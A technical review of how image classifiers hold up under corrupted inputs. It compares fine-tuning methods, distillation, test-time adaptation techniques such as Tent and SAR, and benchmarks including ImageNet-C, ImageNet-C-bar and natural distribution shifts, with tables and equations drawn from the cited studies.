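Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether backbones (pre-trained networks without their last layer) that are robust on ImageNet stay robust on other tasks. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, one with adversarial noise training, one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size with no special robustness training.

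Each backbone was fine-tuned on clean images for three tasks: detecting objects (COCO), labelling every pixel (ADE20K) and classifying images (CIFAR-10). The table shows the share of its clean score that each model lost, averaged over the 15 corruption types.

| Backbone | ImageNet, before transfer | COCO | ADE20K | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 5.4% |
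| Adversarial noise | 15.8% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 7.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 9.1% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Swin-T | 15.1% | 18.1% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

DeepAugment and AugMix nearly halved the performance lost to corruption on ImageNet, but after full fine-tuning they reduced the loss by only 4.7 points on COCO and 3.0 on ADE20K. When Yamada and Otani froze the backbone and trained only the parts added for the new task, the reduction was about 12 points on both, averaged over the four corruption families. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to have erased well over half of the advantage. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least, though the four models were within 2 points of each other.

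Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture carries over better than robustness training, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Swin-T did best on COCO and ADE20K, where its training settings differed from those of the ResNets, according to the supplement to *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*. Swin-T lost the most on CIFAR-10, where all four models had the same settings.

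A smaller percentage loss from corruption can also come with a lower score on corrupted images. In the supplement, applying PRIME's random image changes during fine-tuning cut the loss on COCO from 22.3% to 21.2%, but the score on corrupted images fell from 28.3 to 24.8 because the clean score dropped from 36.4 to 31.5.

The paper doesn't give the severity of its corruptions, but they were probably mild. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 17.3% of its accuracy on ImageNet, while the one Zimmerli and colleagues tested lost about 16% at severity 1 and 39% on average over all five levels.

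### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT, a method from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), keeps the network from before fine-tuning and averages its weights with the new ones. As *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) writes it, the combined weights are

$$\theta_e=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, $\alpha=0.5$ gives 0.4. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the two.

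Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because the fine-tuned network usually stays close enough to the original that the weights in between also have a low loss. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* found that a middle value of $\alpha$ was less suitable for its training method, possibly because that method moves the weights too far.

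The original tests of WiSE-FT used unfamiliar photographs and drawings. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on corrupted images in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. They fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on other image sets with ImageNet's classes, such as sketches or objects in odd positions, then measured accuracy on ImageNet-C over all five severity levels.

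The table shows three versions of ViT-B/16. AugReg is a training recipe with strong augmentation, including changes to brightness and contrast. Each figure is an average over five fine-tuning sets and excludes the sets of cartoons and drawings made from ImageNet's validation photographs, because ImageNet-C contains the same photographs.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k, AugReg | ImageNet, sharpness-aware |
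|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 66.5% | 54.6% |
| Full | 54.9% | 57.2% | 54.0% |
| Last layer only | 57.8% | 64.7% | 54.5% |
| Last layer, then full | 56.4% | 60.8% | 54.4% |
| LoRA | 57.3% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.1% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C for all three models, and by 9 points for the most robust one. Averaging the weights recovered all or nearly all of the loss, and two of the averaged models were more accurate on corrupted images than the originals.

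The methods that preserved robustness also learned less of the new data. Hwang and colleagues report accuracy on the fine-tuning images themselves for a fourth ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose from 38.0% before fine-tuning to 98.4% with full fine-tuning, 71.2% with WiSE-FT and only 41.8% with LoRA. LoRA may therefore have retained robustness well in this study only because it hardly changed the model.

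### Small added modules on medical images

In a study of medical images, training small modules worked better for learning the new task than full fine-tuning. In *MoPET*, Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pre-trained transformers on each of twelve clean datasets, including chest X-rays, blood cells and skin lesions. They then tested the models on MedMNIST-C, which contains corrupted versions of these datasets.

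Besides LoRA, they tested three other methods that train few weights. BOFT rotates the existing weight matrices, FourierFT builds the change to each matrix from a few wave patterns, and AdaptFormer adds small two-layer networks. The middle columns show the fall in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, in percentage points.

| Method | CLIP | DINO | DINOv3 | Clean accuracy, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
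| Full fine-tuning | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 86.5% |
| LoRA | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 89.0% |
| BOFT | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 88.6% |
| FourierFT | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 86.7% |
| AdaptFormer | 14.8 | 19.9 | 29.9 | 79.8% |

LoRA lost the least accuracy on corrupted images with CLIP and DINO. With DINOv3, full fine-tuning lost the least and LoRA was a close second, but LoRA was probably more accurate on corrupted images. Subtracting each method's loss from its clean accuracy gives about 84% for LoRA and 82% for full fine-tuning.

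The best backbone depended on the fine-tuning method. Of the three backbones, DINOv3 had the smallest loss with full fine-tuning and the largest with AdaptFormer. Statistical tests over all methods found no reliable difference between any two backbones on corrupted images, but averaging over methods hides this change in rank.

AdaptFormer's poor results may be due to its settings. It also had the lowest clean accuracy on DINOv3, so it hadn't learned the tasks well. Doerrich and colleagues trained all the small modules at the same learning rate and put them all in the attention layers, but AdaptFormer was designed for a different part of the transformer. The 29.9-point loss is a good reason to test a module before using it, but it isn't enough to reject AdaptFormer in general.

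The published comparison on corrupted images doesn't include MoPET, which combines 32 LoRA and BOFT modules in each layer and chooses among them for each input.

### Copying robustness from a teacher

Another approach is to take the robustness from a second network. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, used teachers trained on the 15 main corruption types, on a simpler dataset than the student's. The student first learned its own task from clean images. It then trained further on the same clean images, with the loss

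$$\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(U,V)\big)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\alpha$ now sets the balance between the two terms. $U$ and $V$ hold the features that one layer of the teacher and one layer of the student produce for the same batch of images. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures whether both networks treat the same images as similar:

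$$\mathrm{CKA}(U,V)=\frac{\|V^\top U\|_F^2}{\|U^\top U\|_F\,\|V^\top V\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, after centring each feature on zero. (The paper also squares the norms in the denominator, but then two identical networks would not score 1.) The teacher never has to name the student's classes. If it places a sharp picture of a fox near one of a wolf and far from one of a bus, the student can copy that arrangement.

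The next table compares BIRD with fine-tuning the robust teacher itself on the student's clean images. "Learning without forgetting" is full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the features away from the teacher's. The "all images" columns include clean images and all five severity levels of four corruption types that the teachers were not trained on. Every figure is an average over three convolutional architectures.

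| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, all images | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 76.1% | 52.6% | 56.5% | 21.3% |
| Last layer only | 19.7% | 17.3% | 28.2% | 21.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.1% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 21.5% |
| Last layer, then full | 73.1% | 50.5% | 49.8% | 24.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | 76.4% | 54.9% | 54.4% | 24.6% |
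| BIRD | 73.8% | 57.1% | 53.7% | 25.7% |

The teachers learned from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 tests and from CIFAR-100 for the TinyImageNet tests. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

Full fine-tuning erased almost all of the teachers' robustness. A robust CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-100 images scored only 0.4 points higher than a network that had never been trained on corrupted images. Freezing the features worked far worse, because features learned for ten classes contain too little information to distinguish a hundred.

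BIRD raised accuracy over all CIFAR-100 images by 4.5 points but lowered it by just over 2 points on clean ones. The overall gain closed about a third of the gap to networks trained directly on corrupted images, compared with a sixth for learning without forgetting. BIRD's lead over the best alternative ranged from almost nothing to 2.8 points, depending on the architecture and dataset.

Two of the four test corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble corruptions the teachers had trained on, so the gain on truly unfamiliar ones could be smaller. BIRD's students also started from networks already trained on the new task, while the other methods started from the teacher.

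The teacher can be much smaller than the student. A MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-152, which is 25 times larger, from 24.4% to 28.6% over all TinyImageNet images. Across 432 teacher-student pairs, the best single predictor of success was how well the teacher's features still indicated the right class under corruption, which explained over half of the variation in the results.

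### Backbone, method and training settings

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of a better backbone from that of a better fine-tuning method. In the clearest example, Hwang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on LAION-2B and fully fine-tuned it on the clean ImageNet validation photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 63.0% to 41.8%, even though ImageNet-C is made from the same photographs. The accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet rose from 56.0% to 59.5% after the same fine-tuning.

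Most of that drop in accuracy came from the training settings rather than the backbone. Across the whole benchmark, full fine-tuning lowered the LAION-2B model's accuracy on the other image sets by 38.1 points on average. With another optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and a learning rate a hundred times lower, the drop was only 4.8 points, and the model still learned the new images almost perfectly. Models pre-trained on web images were still the worst affected, so the backbone also mattered.

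The best mixture for WiSE-FT also depended on the backbone. For the LAION-2B model, an equal average of old and new weights lost 21.6 points, while using only 10% of the new weights cut the loss to 2.4 points. Hwang and colleagues chose the 10% value using the test results, so the 2.4-point figure is somewhat optimistic.

It is also unclear whether the ranking of methods holds at every severity level. MedMNIST-C gives each test image either one random corruption at a random strength or none, so the published losses mix mild and severe cases. Hwang and colleagues average over the five levels. Pogoncheff and Beyeler report results by severity, but they tested neither LoRA nor weight averaging.

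In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested corruptions only at severity 5. A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks. The paper's own method, GMixout, trains a changing random subset of the weights and keeps a running average of the results.

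| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.3% | 33.3% |
| Last layer only | 74.1% | 42.9% |
| Last layer, then full | 74.6% | 43.0% |
| LoRA | 89.9% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.7% | 57.6% |
| GMixout | 90.9% | 62.1% |
| Model soup | 91.1% | 63.0% |

Clean fine-tuning raised accuracy on corrupted images here by up to 30 points, because the original CLIP model was poor at recognising such small pictures. When the starting model can barely do the task, learning the task matters more than preserving the old features. Training the last layer first and then the full model was barely more accurate than training the last layer alone, even on clean images. The second stage therefore can't have changed much, so this result is a poor test of the two-stage method.

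LoRA matched full fine-tuning on clean images but was 2.6 points behind at severity 5, whereas it was ahead in all three ImageNet-C comparisons above. Severity could be the reason, but the datasets, backbones and training settings also differ. Testing the same fine-tuned models at each of the five levels would show whether severity explains the difference. Weight averaging did well in both studies, so it is the safer choice when the severity of future corruption is unknown.

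## Adapting the model at test time

The methods described so far finish training before testing. Test-time adaptation also adjusts the model to the corrupted images while it is in use, without their labels. This is realistic when a corruption such as a dirty lens or a sandstorm affects a long run of images, because even unlabelled images contain information about how the inputs have changed.

The original ImageNet-C protocol assumes that a model classifies each image on its own, so it does not account for test-time adaptation. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting three scores: one without adaptation, one after adapting to batches of 8 images, and one after adapting to all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. An adapted model uses more information than a fixed one, including the fact that the images in a batch share a corruption, so its score should not be ranked with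 those of fixed models.

### Replacing the batch statistics

The simplest method leaves the trained weights alone. It replaces the stored mean and variance in each batch normalisation layer, which may not fit corrupted images, with values from the test images. Small batches give unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues blend the two:

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar v=(1-w)\,v_s+w\,v_t,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+N}$$

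Here $\mu$ is the mean and $v$ is the variance, while $s$ marks stored values and $t$ marks test-batch values. The test batch's weight $w$ depends on $n$, the number of test images, and $N$, the number of images the stored values count for. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, the stored values get two-thirds of the weight.

The table shows a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C, which is 76.7% without adaptation.

| Test images per batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=128$ |
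|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 512 | 62.4% | 62.3% | 61.9% |

Adapting to a single image can help because each layer averages over all positions in the image, but only if the stored values keep most of the weight. With hundreds of images, their weight hardly matters. A running average over past images also works well, even when the images arrive one at a time.

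With all 50,000 images, the mCE was 62.2%, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Benz and colleagues independently found that the same replacement improves robustness. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) reports an mCE of 60.3% for its own ResNet-50. In its CIFAR-10-C tests at severity 5, increasing the batch size beyond about 100 images helped little.

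Corruption lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points on average, and new statistics recovered 11.5 of them, or 31%. The images behind that recovery therefore still contained the information needed to classify them correctly. The rest of the loss could come from damaged features or missing information, so this result doesn't establish Schneider and colleagues' suggestion that changes in the mean and variance explain most of the loss.

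The adapted network also did much better than the versions without batch normalisation, whose mCE was about 72%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption shifts activations in those networks too, but that the shift is harder to correct.

Adaptation also helped most networks that were already more robust:

| Network | mCE, fixed | mCE, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 63.4% | 53.6% |
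| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6% | 56.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| Larger ResNeXt-101, same Instagram images | 45.7% | 47.3% |

Test-time adaptation no longer helped networks that had been pre-trained on billions of web images, and it made the largest one slightly worse. Training on such varied images may already have removed most of the mismatch between training and test images.

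The method also depends on the test images sharing a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, adaptation lowered the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It may still improve calibration on such mixtures, since *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* found better calibration with up to 19 corruption types at once.

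### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and trained part of the network on the unlabelled test images. After rescaling an activation to $\hat a$, a normalisation layer outputs $\gamma\hat a+\beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Tent adjusts only these values, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters:

1. Normalise a batch of test images with its own mean and variance.
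2. Classify the images and keep the answers.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability given to class $k$.
4. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. Use the new values for the next batch.

Lower entropy means a more confident prediction. With two classes, changing the predicted probabilities from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10% cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33, whether or not the favoured class is correct. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. That link is weak, since changes in entropy and in the true loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22 on CIFAR-100-C.

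Tent lowered a ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for replacing the normalization statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, most of the gain came from replacing the statistics, which cut a smaller ResNet's error from 40.8% to 17.3%. Tent cut it to 14.3%. In the CIFAR tests, the network was adapted to the test set before it classified the images, which is easier than adapting during use.

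### How adaptation collapses

A model can reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class with complete confidence. Tent uses no labels, so its entropy loss does not penalize this error.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested Tent under three harder conditions: with the 15 corruption types mixed together, with images arriving one at a time, and with images arriving grouped by class. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The researchers tested SAR and SAR², two remedies described below, only on the networks without batch normalisation.

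| Network | Condition | Fixed | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Mixed | 18.0% | 2.3% | – | – |
| | One at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| | Class order | 18.0% | 2.1% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Mixed | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| | One at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
| | Class order | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
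| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | Mixed | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 61.2% |
| | One at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| | Class order | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |

The accuracy of the ResNet with batch normalisation fell almost to chance in all three conditions. Its batch statistics fail even before entropy is minimised. If a batch contains only goldfish, for example, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what goldfish have in common. Group and layer normalisation avoid this problem because they compute statistics for each image separately.

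A group-normalised ResNet can still collapse during adaptation. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, it gradually assigned all images to one class. Its gradients grew sharply and then shrank to almost zero, leaving the model stuck. At severity 3, the gradients stayed stable.

The transformer had similar failures on some corruptions, which its average accuracy doesn't show. With images in class order, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on defocus blur from 29.1% to 54.4%, but lowered it on shot noise from 6.7% to 1.4% and on snow from 15.8% to 7.7%.

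### Remedies for collapse

SAR (Niu et al., 2023) adds three safeguards to Tent. It skips images whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum, because they tend to produce large, unreliable gradients. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation so that one bad update does less damage. It restores the original values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

The researchers added the safeguards one at a time, with images in class order:

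| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| Skipping uncertain images | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| Sharpness-aware updates as well | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| Resetting as well | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The transformer's last gain came entirely from snow and frost, where accuracy more than doubled, so the first two safeguards had not prevented collapse on those corruptions.

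Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, looked for warning signs inside the network. Before collapse, its features became biased towards particular classes, and as it collapsed, they became strongly correlated with one another. SAR² keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and penalises both changes. To measure the bias, it classifies the average of these class averages, which should not resemble any one class:

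$$I=\ln C+\sum_{k=1}^{C}p'_k\ln p'_k$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $p'_k$ is the probability given to class $k$. The penalty is 0 if all classes are equally likely and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, if one class gets all the probability. Because the averages persist between batches, the method works even with single images.

SAR² had the highest average accuracy in all three conditions, but its lead over other recent methods was sometimes small. On the transformer, ReCAP, which selects images by how stable their predictions are, came within 2 points of it each time. The advantage of SAR² was clearer in a longer test, where the group-normalised ResNet went from one corruption to the next without being reset. SAR² averaged 49.3%, compared with 30.6% for the fixed network and 27.4% for SAR.

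The extra safeguards add some computing time. Processing 50,000 images took 110 seconds with Tent, 115 with SAR and 226 with SAR². MEMO keeps errors from accumulating by adapting to altered copies of each image and then resetting the network, but it took over 15 hours and reached only 39.1% accuracy on the transformer.

*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tested another variant under the same three conditions. With single images, the variant had the best accuracy on every corruption except elastic transformation, in a comparison that included SAR but not SAR².

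### Mild corruption and clean images

Most results for test-time adaptation come from severity 5, where there is the most room to improve on a fixed model. The CIFAR results for Tent, the main comparisons for SAR and SAR², and all the tests in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* use only that level. A method that does very well at severity 5 could still be a poor choice for a camera that usually takes clear pictures.

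Both studies by Niu and colleagues also include severity 3, with the corruption types mixed:

| Network | Fixed | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 39.7% | 41.1% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 54.0% | 33.1% | 57.4% | 59.8% |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | 53.8% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 72.9% |

Tent raised the transformer's accuracy by 16 points at severity 3 but lowered it by 13 at severity 5. Tent can also fail under moderate corruption, as its collapse on the group-normalised ResNet shows. SAR² raised accuracy at both levels, with gains on the transformer of 19 points at severity 3 and 31 at severity 5.

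Replacing the statistics raises accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across the five severity levels, and some of that gain must come from levels below 5. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 18.0% of images right at severity 5. If the whole gain came from that level, accuracy there would have to rise by 57.5 points to 75.5%, nearly the same as on clean images. The averages don't show whether replacing the statistics helps at severity 1.

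Test-time adaptation offers little benefit on clean images. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing batch normalization statistics from test images did not improve accuracy on clean ImageNet, and that large batches were needed to match the accuracy obtained with the stored training statistics. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues report that Tent did not increase the error on clean images.

Adaptation can greatly increase a model's error on clean images if the model keeps its adjustments after the corruption ends. Schneider and colleagues tested this by giving a ResNet-50 the statistics of corrupted images and then showing it clean ones. Its average error was about 94% with statistics from noisy images and 44% with statistics from weather corruptions, compared with 24% normally. A system that adapts over long periods therefore needs to detect when conditions improve.

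### Confidence after adaptation

Entropy minimisation directly rewards confident predictions, so it can make a model overconfident even when accuracy improves. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* found that calibration error on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise tripled as Tent adapted the model.

The same paper, from December 2025, introduced a correction called SICL, based on style invariance. SICL randomly changes the mean and spread of the features from the network's first layer, which mostly alters an image's style and not its content. It makes 20 such variants, and the confidence is the share of them that get the original answer. If 18 agree, the confidence is 90%.

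A collapsed model would give the same answer every time and appear completely certain. SICL therefore also scrambles the image's content and lowers the confidence when the answer stays the same. If 2 of 20 scrambled variants keep the original answer, a confidence of 90% falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 81%. SICL changes only the confidence, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

SICL had the lowest calibration error in 63 of 72 comparisons across ResNets and vision transformers. Its error was 13 points lower than the average of four other methods, but one of those did extremely badly on the CIFAR datasets, which raised that average. SICL's average error was 2.5 to 8.3 points lower than that of the best alternative for each dataset and type of image stream. For a ViT-Base adapted with SAR to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time, SICL's error was 11.1%, compared with 11.9% for a simple correction fitted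 on clean images.

### Surgical fine-tuning

Sometimes a few labelled corrupted images are available. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, used a small labelled set to update some of a network's layers and froze the rest. Updating just the first few layers worked best for image corruptions, though later layers were sometimes better for other kinds of change.

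One reason to update so few layers is that full fine-tuning can damage pre-trained features. Lee and colleagues proved that, in an idealised two-layer network, training only the first layer can outperform training both. Their results fit the earlier experiments in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only AlexNet's first three layers.

Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's statistics shifted most in its early and late layers. This is consistent with the case for updating only the early layers, because correcting them also changes the later layers' inputs. Surgical fine-tuning uses labels, so its scores should be compared with those of other fine-tuning methods, not with those of Tent or SAR.

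## Tests on new distortions and real photographs

A training method can score well on ImageNet-C because it makes networks more robust in general, or because the altered images it trains them on happen to look like the test images. Researchers usually keep the exact test corruptions out of training, but different operations can produce similar images. For example, averaging several shifted copies of a photograph produces an effect very similar to motion blur.

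### Similarity between training and test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much this resemblance matters. They took the features $h$ from the last hidden layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and described each image change $t$ by its average effect on them:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big]$$

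Two changes count as similar if they move the features in a similar way, even if they alter different pixels. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training method, and the second term averages over random versions of the corruption. Only the closest alteration counts, because a network can learn from a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

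They then compared 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine simple operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should be smaller on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C by their measure. The resulting test, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles, wave patterns and several unusual kinds of noise. They set its severity levels so that an ordinary network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and chose the corruptions before seeing any augmentation method's results.

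The table shows the error of ResNet-50 networks on both tests. The last two columns give the improvement over ordinary training, in percentage points. AutoAugment applies combinations of operations found by an automated search, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the image.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
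| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost some of its advantage on the new test. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about 60%. The gains in the last three rows are less exact because those networks came from other groups and had different training settings.

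Five other robust models, which relied mainly on architecture, more data or other training procedures, changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, so the new test isn't simply harder.

The remaining gains also depended on a few corruptions. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points but on inverse sparkles by only 2.4. A different set of ten corruptions could therefore have given quite different results.

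### When overlap is legitimate

Few cameras produce checkerboards or concentric waves, so a classifier's failure on ImageNet-C-bar may not matter for a particular use. If a camera on a delivery van will take pictures with motion blur, it makes sense to train the classifier on motion blur. Training on blurred images, as Dodge and Karam did, would be valuable there, even though it didn't help with noise.

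Mintun and colleagues argue that one simple augmentation can protect against many complicated corruptions that resemble it, and that adding dissimilar augmentations to the mixture does little harm. A broad mixture is therefore a reasonable choice when the future corruption is unknown.

Overlap is a problem only when someone presents the resulting score as evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions. To test that robustness, Mintun and colleagues recommend using one set of corruptions for tuning and a dissimilar set for the final test. They consider ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

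### Natural changes in data

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to new, unmodified photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. More accurate models usually do better on any new test set, so they measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts:

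$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is a trend fitted to models without robustness training. If models with 76% on ImageNet typically get 64% on the new photographs, one that gets 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Their main comparison used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that three of the same researchers had helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Several models did much better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on the new photographs.

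Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, and it didn't always work. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes did 2.1 points better than expected, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images did 0.2 points worse.

However, ImageNetV2 doesn't select for blurred, dark or noisy pictures. The weak correlation is good evidence that a corruption score doesn't measure how accurately a model classifies new photographs in general. It is much weaker evidence on whether the score predicts accuracy on photographs that are actually blurred.

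### What web-scale models changed

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported much larger gains on natural changes. Without training on ImageNet, CLIP models reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and the natural test sets by up to 75%.

CLIP's robustness to natural changes seems to come mainly from the variety of its training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) shows that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the size of the training set alone doesn't explain it. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on web collections are robust to natural changes but those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures are not, so captions can't explain the robustness either.

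The kind of variety in the training images also matters. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered certain styles out of the images used to train CLIP models. This changed the models' effective robustness on drawings and sketches but hardly affected it on natural photographs, which the filter had left in the training data.

Even in models trained on web data, robustness to natural shifts differs from robustness to synthetic corruptions. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the smaller CLIP model did barely better than a ResNet-50 on corrupted images. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) also found CLIP sensitive to Gaussian noise and suggests that such noise is rare in CLIP's training images.

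Some recent models do well on both corrupted images and new photographs. *DINOv3* reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, where lower is better, and 81.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with 88.4% on the ImageNet validation set. Taori and colleagues' pessimism about natural changes is therefore out of date. Their warning about corruption scores still holds, because a model can improve on both tests by learning from broad data, without one kind of robustness causing the other.

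### Photographs that were blurred when taken

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested the link with real corruption more directly, using 1,000 blurry photographs. The researchers found them by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021). The table compares errors on these photographs with average errors on ImageNet-C's four blur types.

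| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C blur | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21k | 59% | 54.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
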